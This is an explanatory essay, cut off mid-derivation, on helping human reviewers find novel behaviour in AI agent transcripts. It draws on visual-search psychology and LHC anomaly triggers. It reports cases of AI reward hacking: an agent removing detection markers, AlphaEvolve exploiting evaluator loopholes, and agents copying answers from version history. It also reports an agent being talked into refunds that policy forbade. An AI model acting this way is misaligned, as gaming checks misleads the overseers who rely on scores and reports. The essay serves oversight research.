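# Helping human reviewers notice new behaviour in large volumes of automated search output

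## Why new behaviour is hard to find in large records

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions. Most agents today are built around a language model. They run commands, edit files, search the web and read the results. Companies and researchers run thousands of them, and every attempt leaves a written record. Other automated search programs produce candidate designs and mathematical constructions in even larger numbers. People can read only a small fraction of this output, so reviewing it is largely a matter of deciding which few records to open. That is difficult because most records are routine, and the most important one may show a strategy that nobody thought to look for because nobody expected it.

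A *run* is one attempt by an agent or search program at one task. Its *transcript* is the full record of the instructions, the reasoning, the actions and whatever the environment returned. The *review budget* is the human reading time available for a body of records. *Novel behaviour* is a strategy that the reviewers did not know of or expect. It may be common or rare in the data, and good or bad.

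### What automated search leaves behind

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's record into what the agent receives at the start, a loop of steps, and what it hands in at the end. In each step the model writes some text, often including its reasoning, and calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor. The result goes back to the model and the next step begins. A run may take anywhere from a handful of these calls to thousands. Software called a harness hosts the agent, tracks the steps and handles the grading.

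In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) apply AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind, to 67 mathematical problems. A language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population. A fixed piece of code, the evaluator, runs and scores each new version, and the highest scorers become the parents of the next generation. In the mode the team used most, each program is itself a search routine with a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can. A single call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates, and a person will look at very few of them.

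In software engineering, automated tests often supply the score. Running them produces a list of passes and failures and a long log. In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers on analysing software logs with language models, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) note that the events that best explain a fault are often rare or buried in background messages.

### What a score leaves out

People normally see this output as a score averaged over tasks. An average makes two agents easy to compare, but very different runs can produce the same score. An agent may fix a bug because it understood the problem or because it copied the repair from the project's version history. It may fail because it lacks the skill or because a tool was broken.

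Kirgis and colleagues measured how much flawed tasks can distort scores on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents act as an airline's customer service staff. Its usual score is the share of tasks that an agent gets right in every one of several attempts, in this case five. The team looked for tasks that nearly all agents failed, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed more often, which suggests a faulty answer key. Language models then judged whether the answers had deserved a pass, and the team checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. Removing them raised the average score over 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models had passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks.

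The transcripts also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to let a persistent customer talk it into a refund, credit or upgrade that the airline's policy forbade.

A failed run gives reviewers a reason to look again, but they seldom recheck a successful one. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies and classes nine as detecting abnormal runs and sixteen as diagnosing failures. Diagnosis starts from a failure that somebody has already seen, so nobody diagnoses a run that earned full marks in an unintended way.

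Researchers who work with digital evolution have known about unintended routes to a high score for decades, mostly from stories they told one another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories from the people involved. In one, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some did well by being tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some very tall creatures then improved on earlier jumps nearly tenfold, and he saw why only when he watched them. Each was a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot into the air, so its score was correct even though it hadn't jumped.

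In another story, a system evolved repairs for faulty software. It scored each candidate by how closely its output matched target answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, but when the researchers opened the winning programs, they found them broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, and with nothing left to compare against, the test gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers. Most of the top scorers had done nothing unusual, and the explanation for their scores was in that one candidate's record.

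Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a wide range of walking styles for a six-legged robot. Their program looked for the fastest gait for each combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed it would find no gait for the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground. The program found one, and a video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows.

In all three stories, an odd result prompted somebody to look: a tenfold improvement, many perfect scores, or a gait that should have been impossible. This limits the evidence, because the stories come only from people who noticed something. A loophole that improved results by a few per cent might have given nobody a reason to look. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to look at their simulated solutions regularly.

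Newer systems show the same pattern, called *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring or the test setup instead of doing the task. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in its evaluators, such as code that checked a condition only at separate points when it should have held everywhere. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that was given the task of stopping a model from inventing tool calls and got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect those calls.

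### Unusual, new and bad

Searching for new behaviour is different from searching for anomalies or misbehaviour, although the three overlap. An *anomaly* is a record that is statistically unusual compared with some reference set, so it depends on the data. Whether behaviour is new depends on what the reviewers already know. Misbehaviour is conduct that breaks the rules or defeats the purpose of the task, so it depends on what the reviewers want.

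Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, illustrate the statistical side with pictures of cats, among which a LaPerm is an outlier because the breed is rare. Breeders know the LaPerm well and there is nothing wrong with it, so it is only an anomaly. The same is true of an agent's run that stops after two steps because a server was down.

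For behaviour that is new without being rare or bad, another story from Lehman and colleagues serves well. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections in small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They wanted to know whether evolution would arrive at a textbook design, which steers towards the lamp with small corrections. The robots often got there by spinning instead, in loops that tightened or loosened. These were no freaks. The settings that produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the space of possible designs, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and takes up a tiny part. Spinning also kept working at higher speeds, and the robots got stuck in corners less often. Anyone hunting for the odd one out among those designs might well have picked the textbook robot. (The elbow-walker, by contrast, was new and unusual, and entirely legitimate.)

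Misbehaviour can be common too. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) examined Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that its makers have removed from a software project. The original code remained in the project's version history, and agents were copying it. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 50.0% before the maintainers fixed the problem and 18.8% afterwards, so copying accounted for most of its score. The copying in those transcripts was bad and frequent throughout, but it stopped being new once it was discovered.

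A tool that ranks records by rarity will bring up many harmless records, and it can miss a strategy that half the runs share.

### How much reading it takes

The simplest way to spend a review budget is to read runs at random. Let *p* be the *prevalence* of a behaviour, the share of runs that contain it. One random run lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample includes at least one case is therefore

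1 − (1 − p)^n

| Prevalence | Chance that 300 runs include a case | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Reading time for those runs, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a reviewer who spends 25 hours reading 300 runs has about a 3% chance of reading even one that contains it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 runs, which would take more than a year of full-time reading. In general, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the prevalence. By the same rule, a reviewer who reads 300 runs and finds nothing can be 95% confident only that the prevalence is below about 1%, so a set of 100,000 runs could still contain about a thousand cases.

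Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula counts a case as found once a reviewer opens the transcript. People tend to miss rare targets even when looking straight at them, and a reviewer who recognizes only half the cases needs to read twice as many runs. The formula also treats the runs as independent draws from one pool. Suppose every case comes from one task out of fifty. A reviewer who knew which task it was would need to do only a fiftieth of the reading, but one whose sample left out that task would find no cases.

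When true cases are rare, a filter that checks every run and flags the suspicious ones can still return mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100,000 runs contain 10 true cases, and that a filter catches 90% of the true cases (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It returns 9 true cases and about 1,000 false alarms, so only 0.9% of the flagged runs are true cases (its *precision*). Reading all the flagged runs at five minutes each would take about 84 hours.

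Reading the flagged transcripts would take 84 hours, compared with 8,300 to read everything, and that may be worthwhile for a serious enough behaviour. But precision is low because the cases are rare, and a decent filter cannot do much about that. If the same 100,000 runs held 1,000 true cases, the same filter would return 900 of them with 990 false alarms, so nearly half of the flagged transcripts would be true cases. To match that precision with only 10 cases, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless runs.

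Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators who look for rare and dangerous acts, such as an agent deleting a database, to prioritise avoiding missed cases, since people can easily check the few flagged cases by hand. That seems right for deletions, because a deletion leaves a command that a simple text search can match. The advice is less convincing for vaguer targets such as "the agent did something strange", where a 1% false alarm rate may be hard to achieve and would still leave someone with two working weeks of checking.

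### Searching with and without a description

The 90% recall in the example also could not be measured for behaviour that nobody has thought of, because measuring recall requires known cases and there are none.

*Supervised review* means searching for behaviour that somebody has described in advance, in a rule, a question or a rubric (a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour). Either a person or a *reader model* (a language model that reads, labels or summarizes transcripts for human reviewers) can do the searching. Supervised review is weak at catching behaviour that the description omits. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent listed a project's version history to get at the correct answer. The model rated it as unsuspicious, "a routine investigation step", but recognized the problem after they added a report of the exploit.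 From this one example with one model, they argue that nobody can count on a judge to catch a kind of misbehaviour that it has not been primed to recognize. They do not claim that language models will always be unreliable judges.

*Unsupervised review* surfaces unusual or distinctive behaviour without anyone having to describe it in advance, and a person then judges whether it is a problem. Precision and recall are poor measures of this method because it doesn't classify items itself. Zhong and colleagues instead count how many items a person must look at before reaching the first confirmed problem.

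Many such methods begin by turning each text into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that acts as the text's position in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. In *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025), a language model produces a list of numbers for each fragment of a text, averaging or a similar step merges these into a single list, and an ordinary detection algorithm then works on the result. *Clustering* sorts the points into groups of close neighbours, so that a person can sample a few records from each group. An *outlier score* is higher for records that fit less well with the rest, and reviewers can read from the top of the ranking or set a threshold. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies, in the ideal case, as the points x where p⁺(x) ≤ τ. Here p⁺ is the probability density of normal data and τ is a small threshold. Nobody knows p⁺ for agent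 transcripts, so practical methods use a substitute.

Distance-based methods score a record by how far it is from other records. A common version uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, say the fifth, and treats a record as isolated if that distance is large. Other versions use the distance to the centre of the nearest cluster. The fifth-neighbour score can miss new behaviour that appears in several runs. If six nearly identical runs share an exploit, each has the other five as its nearest neighbours, so all six look ordinary.

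Density-based methods measure how closely other records surround a given record. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Nonlinear Manifold Learning* (2023) gives the local outlier factor as an example. This method compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, and flags the point if its surroundings are much less dense. The comparison is local because density varies across the data. Transcripts of a popular task may be close together while those of an obscure task are far apart, so a gap that is normal for the obscure task would be striking for the popular one.

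Reconstruction-based methods compress each record and rebuild it. An autoencoder is a neural network that does this, typically by squeezing the input x through a narrow middle layer to produce a copy x̂. The outlier score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². A network trained mostly on normal records learns their regularities, so it copies them well but copies records with a different structure poorly. As Ruff and colleagues make clear, this depends on the training data being mostly normal. If a third of the training runs contain the same exploit, the network can learn to rebuild the exploit too, which lowers the exploit's outlier score.

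The choice among these families seems to matter less than the choice of embedding. Xiao and Fan found that deep neural methods had no advantage over simple ones such as nearest-neighbour distance when the embeddings came from large language models, and that the quality of the embedding made a significant difference. Their texts were news items, social media posts and scientific publications, so the finding applies to agent transcripts only by analogy. Zhong and colleagues warn that the raw text of agents' actions can cluster by the software project the agent was working on, so an honest run and a cheating run on the same project may lie side by side, with honest runs on other projects far away. Ruff and colleagues describe a similar problem with images, where a white cat can resemble a dog more than it resembles other cats when compared pixel by pixel.

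A better embedding would fix that, but it would not help with the spinning robots. When most runs share a new strategy, it becomes the norm, and the runs without it stand out. To notice the strategy, a reviewer has to read some typical records as well as the odd ones, or compare the runs with another group that lacks it.

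## Radiologists and baggage screeners: how human attention fails on rare targets

A reviewer can open the right record and still fail to notice what it contains. Psychologists have measured how often this happens, mostly with people who search medical scans or luggage X-rays. A few teams have recently done the same with people who check AI agents' work.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest CT images for lung nodules, which are small round growths that can be early cancers. Each set was a stack of slices that the radiologist scrolled through. The team had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight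 at it. The team also gave the task to 25 people without medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla. Training may therefore help a little, but four successful radiologists are weak evidence for this.

This is *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something plainly visible because attention is on something else. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) attributes it to the limits of ordinary vision. The eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second. In a typical laboratory display, the area around that spot may hold 17 recognizable items, but a person has time to identify at most 8 to 12 of them. Which ones they identify depends on the task. A radiologist looking for small, white, round things will pick those over a large, dark, irregular shape.

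Viewers can fail to recognize an item even when it attracts their attention. They identify it from evidence that builds up over a fraction of a second, and they need more evidence for an unlikely object than for a likely one. If they don't identify the item quickly, their attention moves on. Meanwhile, their rough impression of the whole scene makes them feel they have seen everything in it.

Radiologists can also miss unexpected findings that, unlike the gorilla, matter to patients. In *The invisible breast cancer*, a 2021 study listed in the 2024 review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Lauren Williams and colleagues had 50 radiologists search chest scans for lung nodules, and 66% missed a large breast mass. The instructions made far more difference than experience did. When the team asked 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only one missed the mass.

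However, adding "and anything else unusual" to a list of specific targets may not be enough. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched the same pictures for specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for broad categories, such as any animal. When category targets were rarer than specific ones, people missed 37.5% of the category targets and only 5% of the specific ones. Wolfe and colleagues think that searchers adjust the time they give each item to suit the targets they recognize fastest, which leaves too little time to judge whether an item belongs to a category. A reviewer who is given a list of known exploits and asked to report anything odd has a similar task.

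### When the target is rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This *low-prevalence effect* has turned up repeatedly. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, give a miss rate of 30–40% for targets that appear in 1–2% of displays.

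One proposed cause is that people stop searching too early. After many correct "nothing here" answers, they speed up until they usually stop before they would have reached a target.

The other is a change in how much evidence people want before they say yes. If the prevalence is *p*, a searcher who wants to make as few errors as possible should say yes only when what they see is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely with a target present as without one. At a prevalence of 50% that ratio is 1, so they should say yes whenever the evidence favours a target at all. At 1% it is 99, so they should dismiss most things that look only somewhat suspicious. This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If a miss is C times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio drops to (1 − p)/(pC), so at 1% prevalence a searcher who treats a miss as 99 times worse should again say yes whenever the evidence favours a target.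 People respond to such incentives at least partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, although prevalence had the stronger influence.

The two causes have different effects, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports both. When targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects and decide sooner that no target is present, which fits early quitting. They also raise fewer false alarms, which fits a higher threshold for reporting a target.

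Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, offered a less worrying explanation. They suspected that people often did see the rare target but had already pressed "no" out of habit. Twenty people each searched 1,400 displays for a tool among grey pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them had a key that reversed their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | Tools missed with the key, before corrections | Tools missed with the key, after corrections |
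|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Corrections removed more than half of the misses on rare tools, and nearly all the corrections changed a wrong "no" to a "yes". The corrected miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect errors once people can correct themselves, but the table supports a weaker claim. With ten people in the group, the lack of a statistically significant difference is poor evidence that there was none.

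They also argued that the effect should not trouble radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while their own volunteers took less than three. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a screening service, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news summary, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. The session also differed from the clinic in other ways, such as having no patient waiting for the answer, but slips of the finger can hardly explain a gap that large.

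Eye tracking supports this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for two letter shapes, each present in a tenth of the displays. The searchers missed 32% of the targets. In more than half of those misses, their eyes never landed on the target, and a correction key can't help with those. In Mitroff's later analysis of a luggage-screening game, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

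People don't always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect, even in novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Hasty answers seem to cause some of the misses in fast searches. Much of the rest seems to come from people ending the search early and needing stronger evidence before they report a target.

### Long sessions and first finds

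Performance also falls the longer people watch. Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and about one in four during the second. Psychologists call this a decline in *vigilance*. Researchers long attributed it to a fading ability to tell signals from noise, but Wolfe and colleagues cite newer work that attributes it to a growing reluctance to report a target, as also happens when targets are rare.

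The dial is an imperfect model for reading transcripts. A double step lasts only a moment, but scans and transcripts stay in view until the reader moves on, a point *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes about scans. Time may still matter, because Wolfe and Choi (2025) found in *Error-prone states in visual search* that misses of visible targets came in clusters, particularly when searchers got no feedback.

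Finding one thing can also stop people from finding the next, which radiologists call "satisfaction of search". In experiments by Kevin Berbaum and colleagues, readers detected fewer of the other abnormalities in a chest X-ray when a nodule had been added to it. A transcript with one obvious fault, such as a crashed tool, could distract a reviewer from a subtler one in the same way.

### People checking the work of AI agents

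Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user for permission before it takes certain actions. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to company figures reported in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic says that approving so many requests leads to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't measure how much they miss, because most requests may deserve approval. Measuring that requires checking how users respond to requests with known errors.

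In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code, and planted errors in four of the tasks. In two of these, the code failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, it had a bug that the checks did not catch. The code for the remaining two tasks was correct. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

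People fixed 28 of the 71 silent bugs for which the team had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the bug and 5.8 minutes on the others. This difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more bugs, since fixing a bug also takes time.

Laziness does not explain the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases people did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One bug made a billing program ignore refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero, while a test with a cancelled charge would have shown nothing wrong. In 35 cases people did produce evidence that could reveal the bug, and in five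 of those they failed to see what it meant. (On-call staff at OpenAI likewise saw an important sign during a run in 2026 and let the run go on.)

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people reading an agent's record after it had finished. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, answers questions by browsing the web and keeps a log of its steps with screenshots. In the last of three small studies, 12 people judged whether its answers were correct. They checked half the answers with the ordinary log and half with a new display that listed the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence. Each person used both displays, on different questions, and took about four minutes per answer.

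Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong, and the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display cut the time they needed to catch an error from 271 to 230 seconds, but it also raised their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

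An earlier study by the same team suggests why a log can mislead. People who saw the agent's work as a flowchart of steps caught 39% of the wrong answers, while those who saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions caught 65%. The questions differed between the displays, so the gap is only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, even though a reasonable plan can contain a badly executed step.

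It is unclear how far the older results apply here. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most experiments on overseeing AI for using artificial checking tasks, and these two used them as well. Errors were also common in both, with two thirds of the first programs in one study and half of the answers in the other being wrong. That should have made errors easier to detect, yet people missed many of them. In a collection where one transcript in a thousand matters, the low-prevalence effect would cause further misses.

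The exact percentages from visual search will not transfer to transcripts, and the hasty keypresses probably won't either, since reading a transcript takes minutes. Early quitting, a high threshold and attention that follows the instructions seem likelier to carry over, because none of them depends on pictures. Wolfe and colleagues apply the same account to proofreading, where typing errors are rare among correct words and readers want to finish. Transcripts are harder to check than spelling, which is visible on the page, because a reviewer has to work out what the balance should have been to notice the ignored refund.

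### What improves detection

Airports test baggage screeners with *Threat Image Projection*, which inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real bag and reveals immediately afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require it, and screeners whose results fall below a set standard must retrain. The same method would let the manager of a transcript review estimate how much the reviewers miss, which is otherwise hard to do. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted transcripts has a recall of about 70% for that kind of case, although with so few plants the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

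Becker and colleagues tested whether planting also improves detection. They added 50 planted targets, with feedback, to 250 ordinary displays, and people found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a follow-up, people searched for both a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. In an eye-tracking version, where one letter made up 80% of the plants, people looked first at shapes that resembled that letter. Planting known exploits among transcripts would therefore probably help reviewers find known exploits, but there is little reason to expect that it would help them discover new ones. Varied plants, including some that fit no description on the reviewers' list, might work better.

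The benefit appears to come from making targets seem more common. To raise a behaviour from 1 in 1,000 transcripts to 1 in 10, a manager would have to plant about 110 transcripts showing it for every 1,000 real ones, and reviewers would have to read those as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

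Short practice blocks are a more concentrated version of the same idea. Reviewers pause partway through their work to review a batch in which half the items contain a target, and they learn after each item whether they were right. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and only this one helped people find rare targets, though it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues got the improvement without more false alarms. If false alarms do increase, a transcript reviewer only has to take a second look at each one, which is easier to bear than a queue at an airport.

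Feedback may also have helped the programmers. Dissanayake and colleagues showed them their results after three tasks, and the share of silent bugs they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. A visible failure seemed to improve attention only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent bugs that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the latter figure comes from six people.

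The evidence for shorter shifts is weaker. Mackworth's result supports them for jobs that involve watching for brief signals, and rest may slow the decline over a session. But rest doesn't make the targets less rare. In Fleck and Mitroff's study, volunteers without a correction key still missed 31% of the rare tools, even though they were offered a break after every 200 displays and warned against answering "no" automatically.

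Second readers have produced mixed results in the laboratory, and whether they help probably depends on why the target was missed. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets are almost completely random. If two readers each miss 30% of such targets independently, both will miss only 9% of them. But people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets again. A second reader also needs to judge independently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so a reviewer should read the transcript before seeing a reader model's label.

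Two readers given the same narrow instructions can miss the same things. In Drew's study, 20 of 24 radiologists missed the gorilla, so two drawn at random from the 24 would both have missed it about 69% of the time. Williams and colleagues got a much larger improvement by widening the instructions, which suggests giving the second reader different instructions from the first.

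## Particle collisions and starlight: choosing what scientists get to see

Automatic filters at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, delete almost all of its data within a few millionths of a second. Physicists there usually cannot go back to look for something they missed, as a radiologist can with a scan. They have therefore had to work out how to keep records of events that nobody predicted, and how to tell a real find from a fluke. Astronomers had a milder version of the problem with the Kepler space telescope. They kept the data, but their software searched it for one kind of pattern.

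### What the trigger throws away

The LHC makes protons collide 40 million times a second. One of its large detectors, the Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS), produces more than 60 terabytes of data a second (Zipper, 2024, *Real-time Anomaly Detection in the CMS Experiment*). CMS can store only about 1,000 collisions a second for detailed analysis, or one in 40,000 (Gandrakota, 2024, *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*). Physicists call the record of one collision an *event*. The *trigger* is the system that chooses which events to keep.

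The trigger has two stages. The first runs on purpose-built chips and uses coarse readings of where energy landed in the detector and where muons (heavy relatives of the electron) passed through. It has about four microseconds for each event, passes on about 100,000 events a second, and discards the other 99.75%. The second stage is a computer cluster that reconstructs the surviving events in more detail and keeps about one in a hundred.

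In the first stage of its trigger, CMS normally applies 141 purpose-built rules and keeps any event that satisfies at least one. A rule might require that the jets, which are sprays of particles, carry more than a certain amount of energy. This very fast form of supervised review worked for the Higgs boson, whose behaviour theorists had predicted. But some theories predict collisions that spread their energy over many low-energy particles, and such an event might not satisfy any of the rules. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, points out that nobody can recover an event once the trigger has rejected it, so every later analysis misses whatever the trigger missed.

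### How the CMS anomaly filters work

CMS has added two filters, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to the first stage. Both use autoencoders, networks that compress a record and then rebuild it approximately, and contain no description of any particular physics.

Training starts with what CMS calls *zero-bias* data. A random trigger collects these events with no preference for any physics signature, as *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes. Almost all collisions are ordinary, so the sample consists almost entirely of ordinary events. The team trained the filters on half of a 2023 sample and tested them on the other half.

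The two filters compress different data. AXOL1TL receives a list of objects that the trigger has already identified: up to ten jets, four electrons or photons, and four muons, plus any imbalance in momentum, which may mean that an invisible particle escaped. Its encoder reduces this list to eight numbers, μ₁ to μ₈, each with a spread σ, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the list from them. CICADA uses rawer data from an earlier stage, an 18 by 14 grid of energy readings that it treats as a picture.

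During training, AXOL1TL's network pays two penalties. One is for rebuilding the event badly. The other is the standard penalty for this type of autoencoder,

½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

which is zero when every μᵢ is 0 and every σᵢ is 1, and grows as they move away from those values. The network therefore keeps common events near zero and tends to move an event far away only if that helps enough with the rebuilding.

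This gives an anomaly score that takes little computation. In the version that ran in 2024, CMS left out the decoder and added up the squares, μ₁² + … + μ₈². In CICADA, a small "student" network learns to predict how badly the full autoencoder would rebuild each picture, and only the student runs in the trigger. The two filters need 50 to 80 billionths of a second to score an event.

The last step is to choose a threshold. The score has no natural point at which an event becomes strange, so CMS sets the threshold according to how many events it can keep. If it can keep 1,000 of 40 million events a second, the threshold is the score that one zero-bias event in 40,000 exceeds. In 2024, CMS ran five thresholds side by side. It stored events above the middle threshold in a reduced form and fully reconstructed only those above the strictest. A manager with a fixed review budget could do the same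 with transcripts, having a larger group summarised and a smaller group read in full.

### What the filters have collected

AXOL1TL began taking data in May 2024 and CICADA that October, according to Pearkes (2025). The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that they had selected more than four billion events by the end of that year. Almost 740 million of these were events that no other first-stage rule would have kept. More than four fifths of the selection therefore duplicated what other rules kept, but these duplicates added little to the first stage's output, and the unique events made up less than 1% of it.

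CMS checked whether the scores were meaningful by looking at events with pairs of muons. Two well-known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, stood out among the events that AXOL1TL had picked, although the filter had been given no information about either. The rarer Z boson was more strongly enriched. In simulations, adding AXOL1TL at 1,000 events a second made the trigger select 46% more events with one hypothetical Higgs boson decay.

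In 2025 CMS introduced a fifth version of AXOL1TL, which scores events by the actual rebuilding error instead of the sum of squares. Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that, for most simulated signals, it catches more events than the fourth version at the same total rate, and that a sixth version is on the way. ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the LHC, started its own filter, GELATO, in May 2025. GELATO still runs far below its intended rate, at one event a second in the first stage against a target of 500.

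None of this has yet produced a discovery, and CMS still has to search the new events for unknown physics. The filters are also biased towards busy events with many particles and a lot of energy, which the ordinary rules mostly catch anyway. Quinnan (2024) shows a dip in AXOL1TL's selection where energetic pairs of jets are plentiful, because common events look less anomalous. The scores can also drift when the beam or the detector changes, so CMS has to monitor them and retrain the networks. A high score may also indicate only a fault. The *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) uses "anomaly detection" for finding both detector noise and possible new physics.

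Pearkes lists three assumptions behind such filters: anomalies are rare in the training data, they differ from the rest, and the filter's inputs show the difference. AI agents can break the first two with exploits that are common or look routine. The third fails if, for example, a filter receives only the names of the tools an agent used, because tool names can't reveal a false statement in the agent's final answer.

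### Classification without labels

An autoencoder evaluates events one at a time, so it can miss a new particle, which might produce events that each look normal but occur in unusual numbers. In *The LHC Olympics 2020*, Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2021) compare this to finding a few extra elephants at the watering hole, as opposed to a flying one. Noticing the excess requires knowing how many such events normally occur.

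One solution is to compare two groups of events. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proved that this can work even when nobody knows which events are which. Suppose that samples 1 and 2 are both mixtures of signal (the interesting events) and background (everything else). Let x stand for the measurements of an event, let p_S(x) and p_B(x) be the probability densities of x for signal and background, and let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of signal in the two samples, with f₁ larger than f₂. Then

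p₁(x) = f₁ p_S(x) + (1 − f₁) p_B(x)

p₂(x) = f₂ p_S(x) + (1 − f₂) p_B(x)

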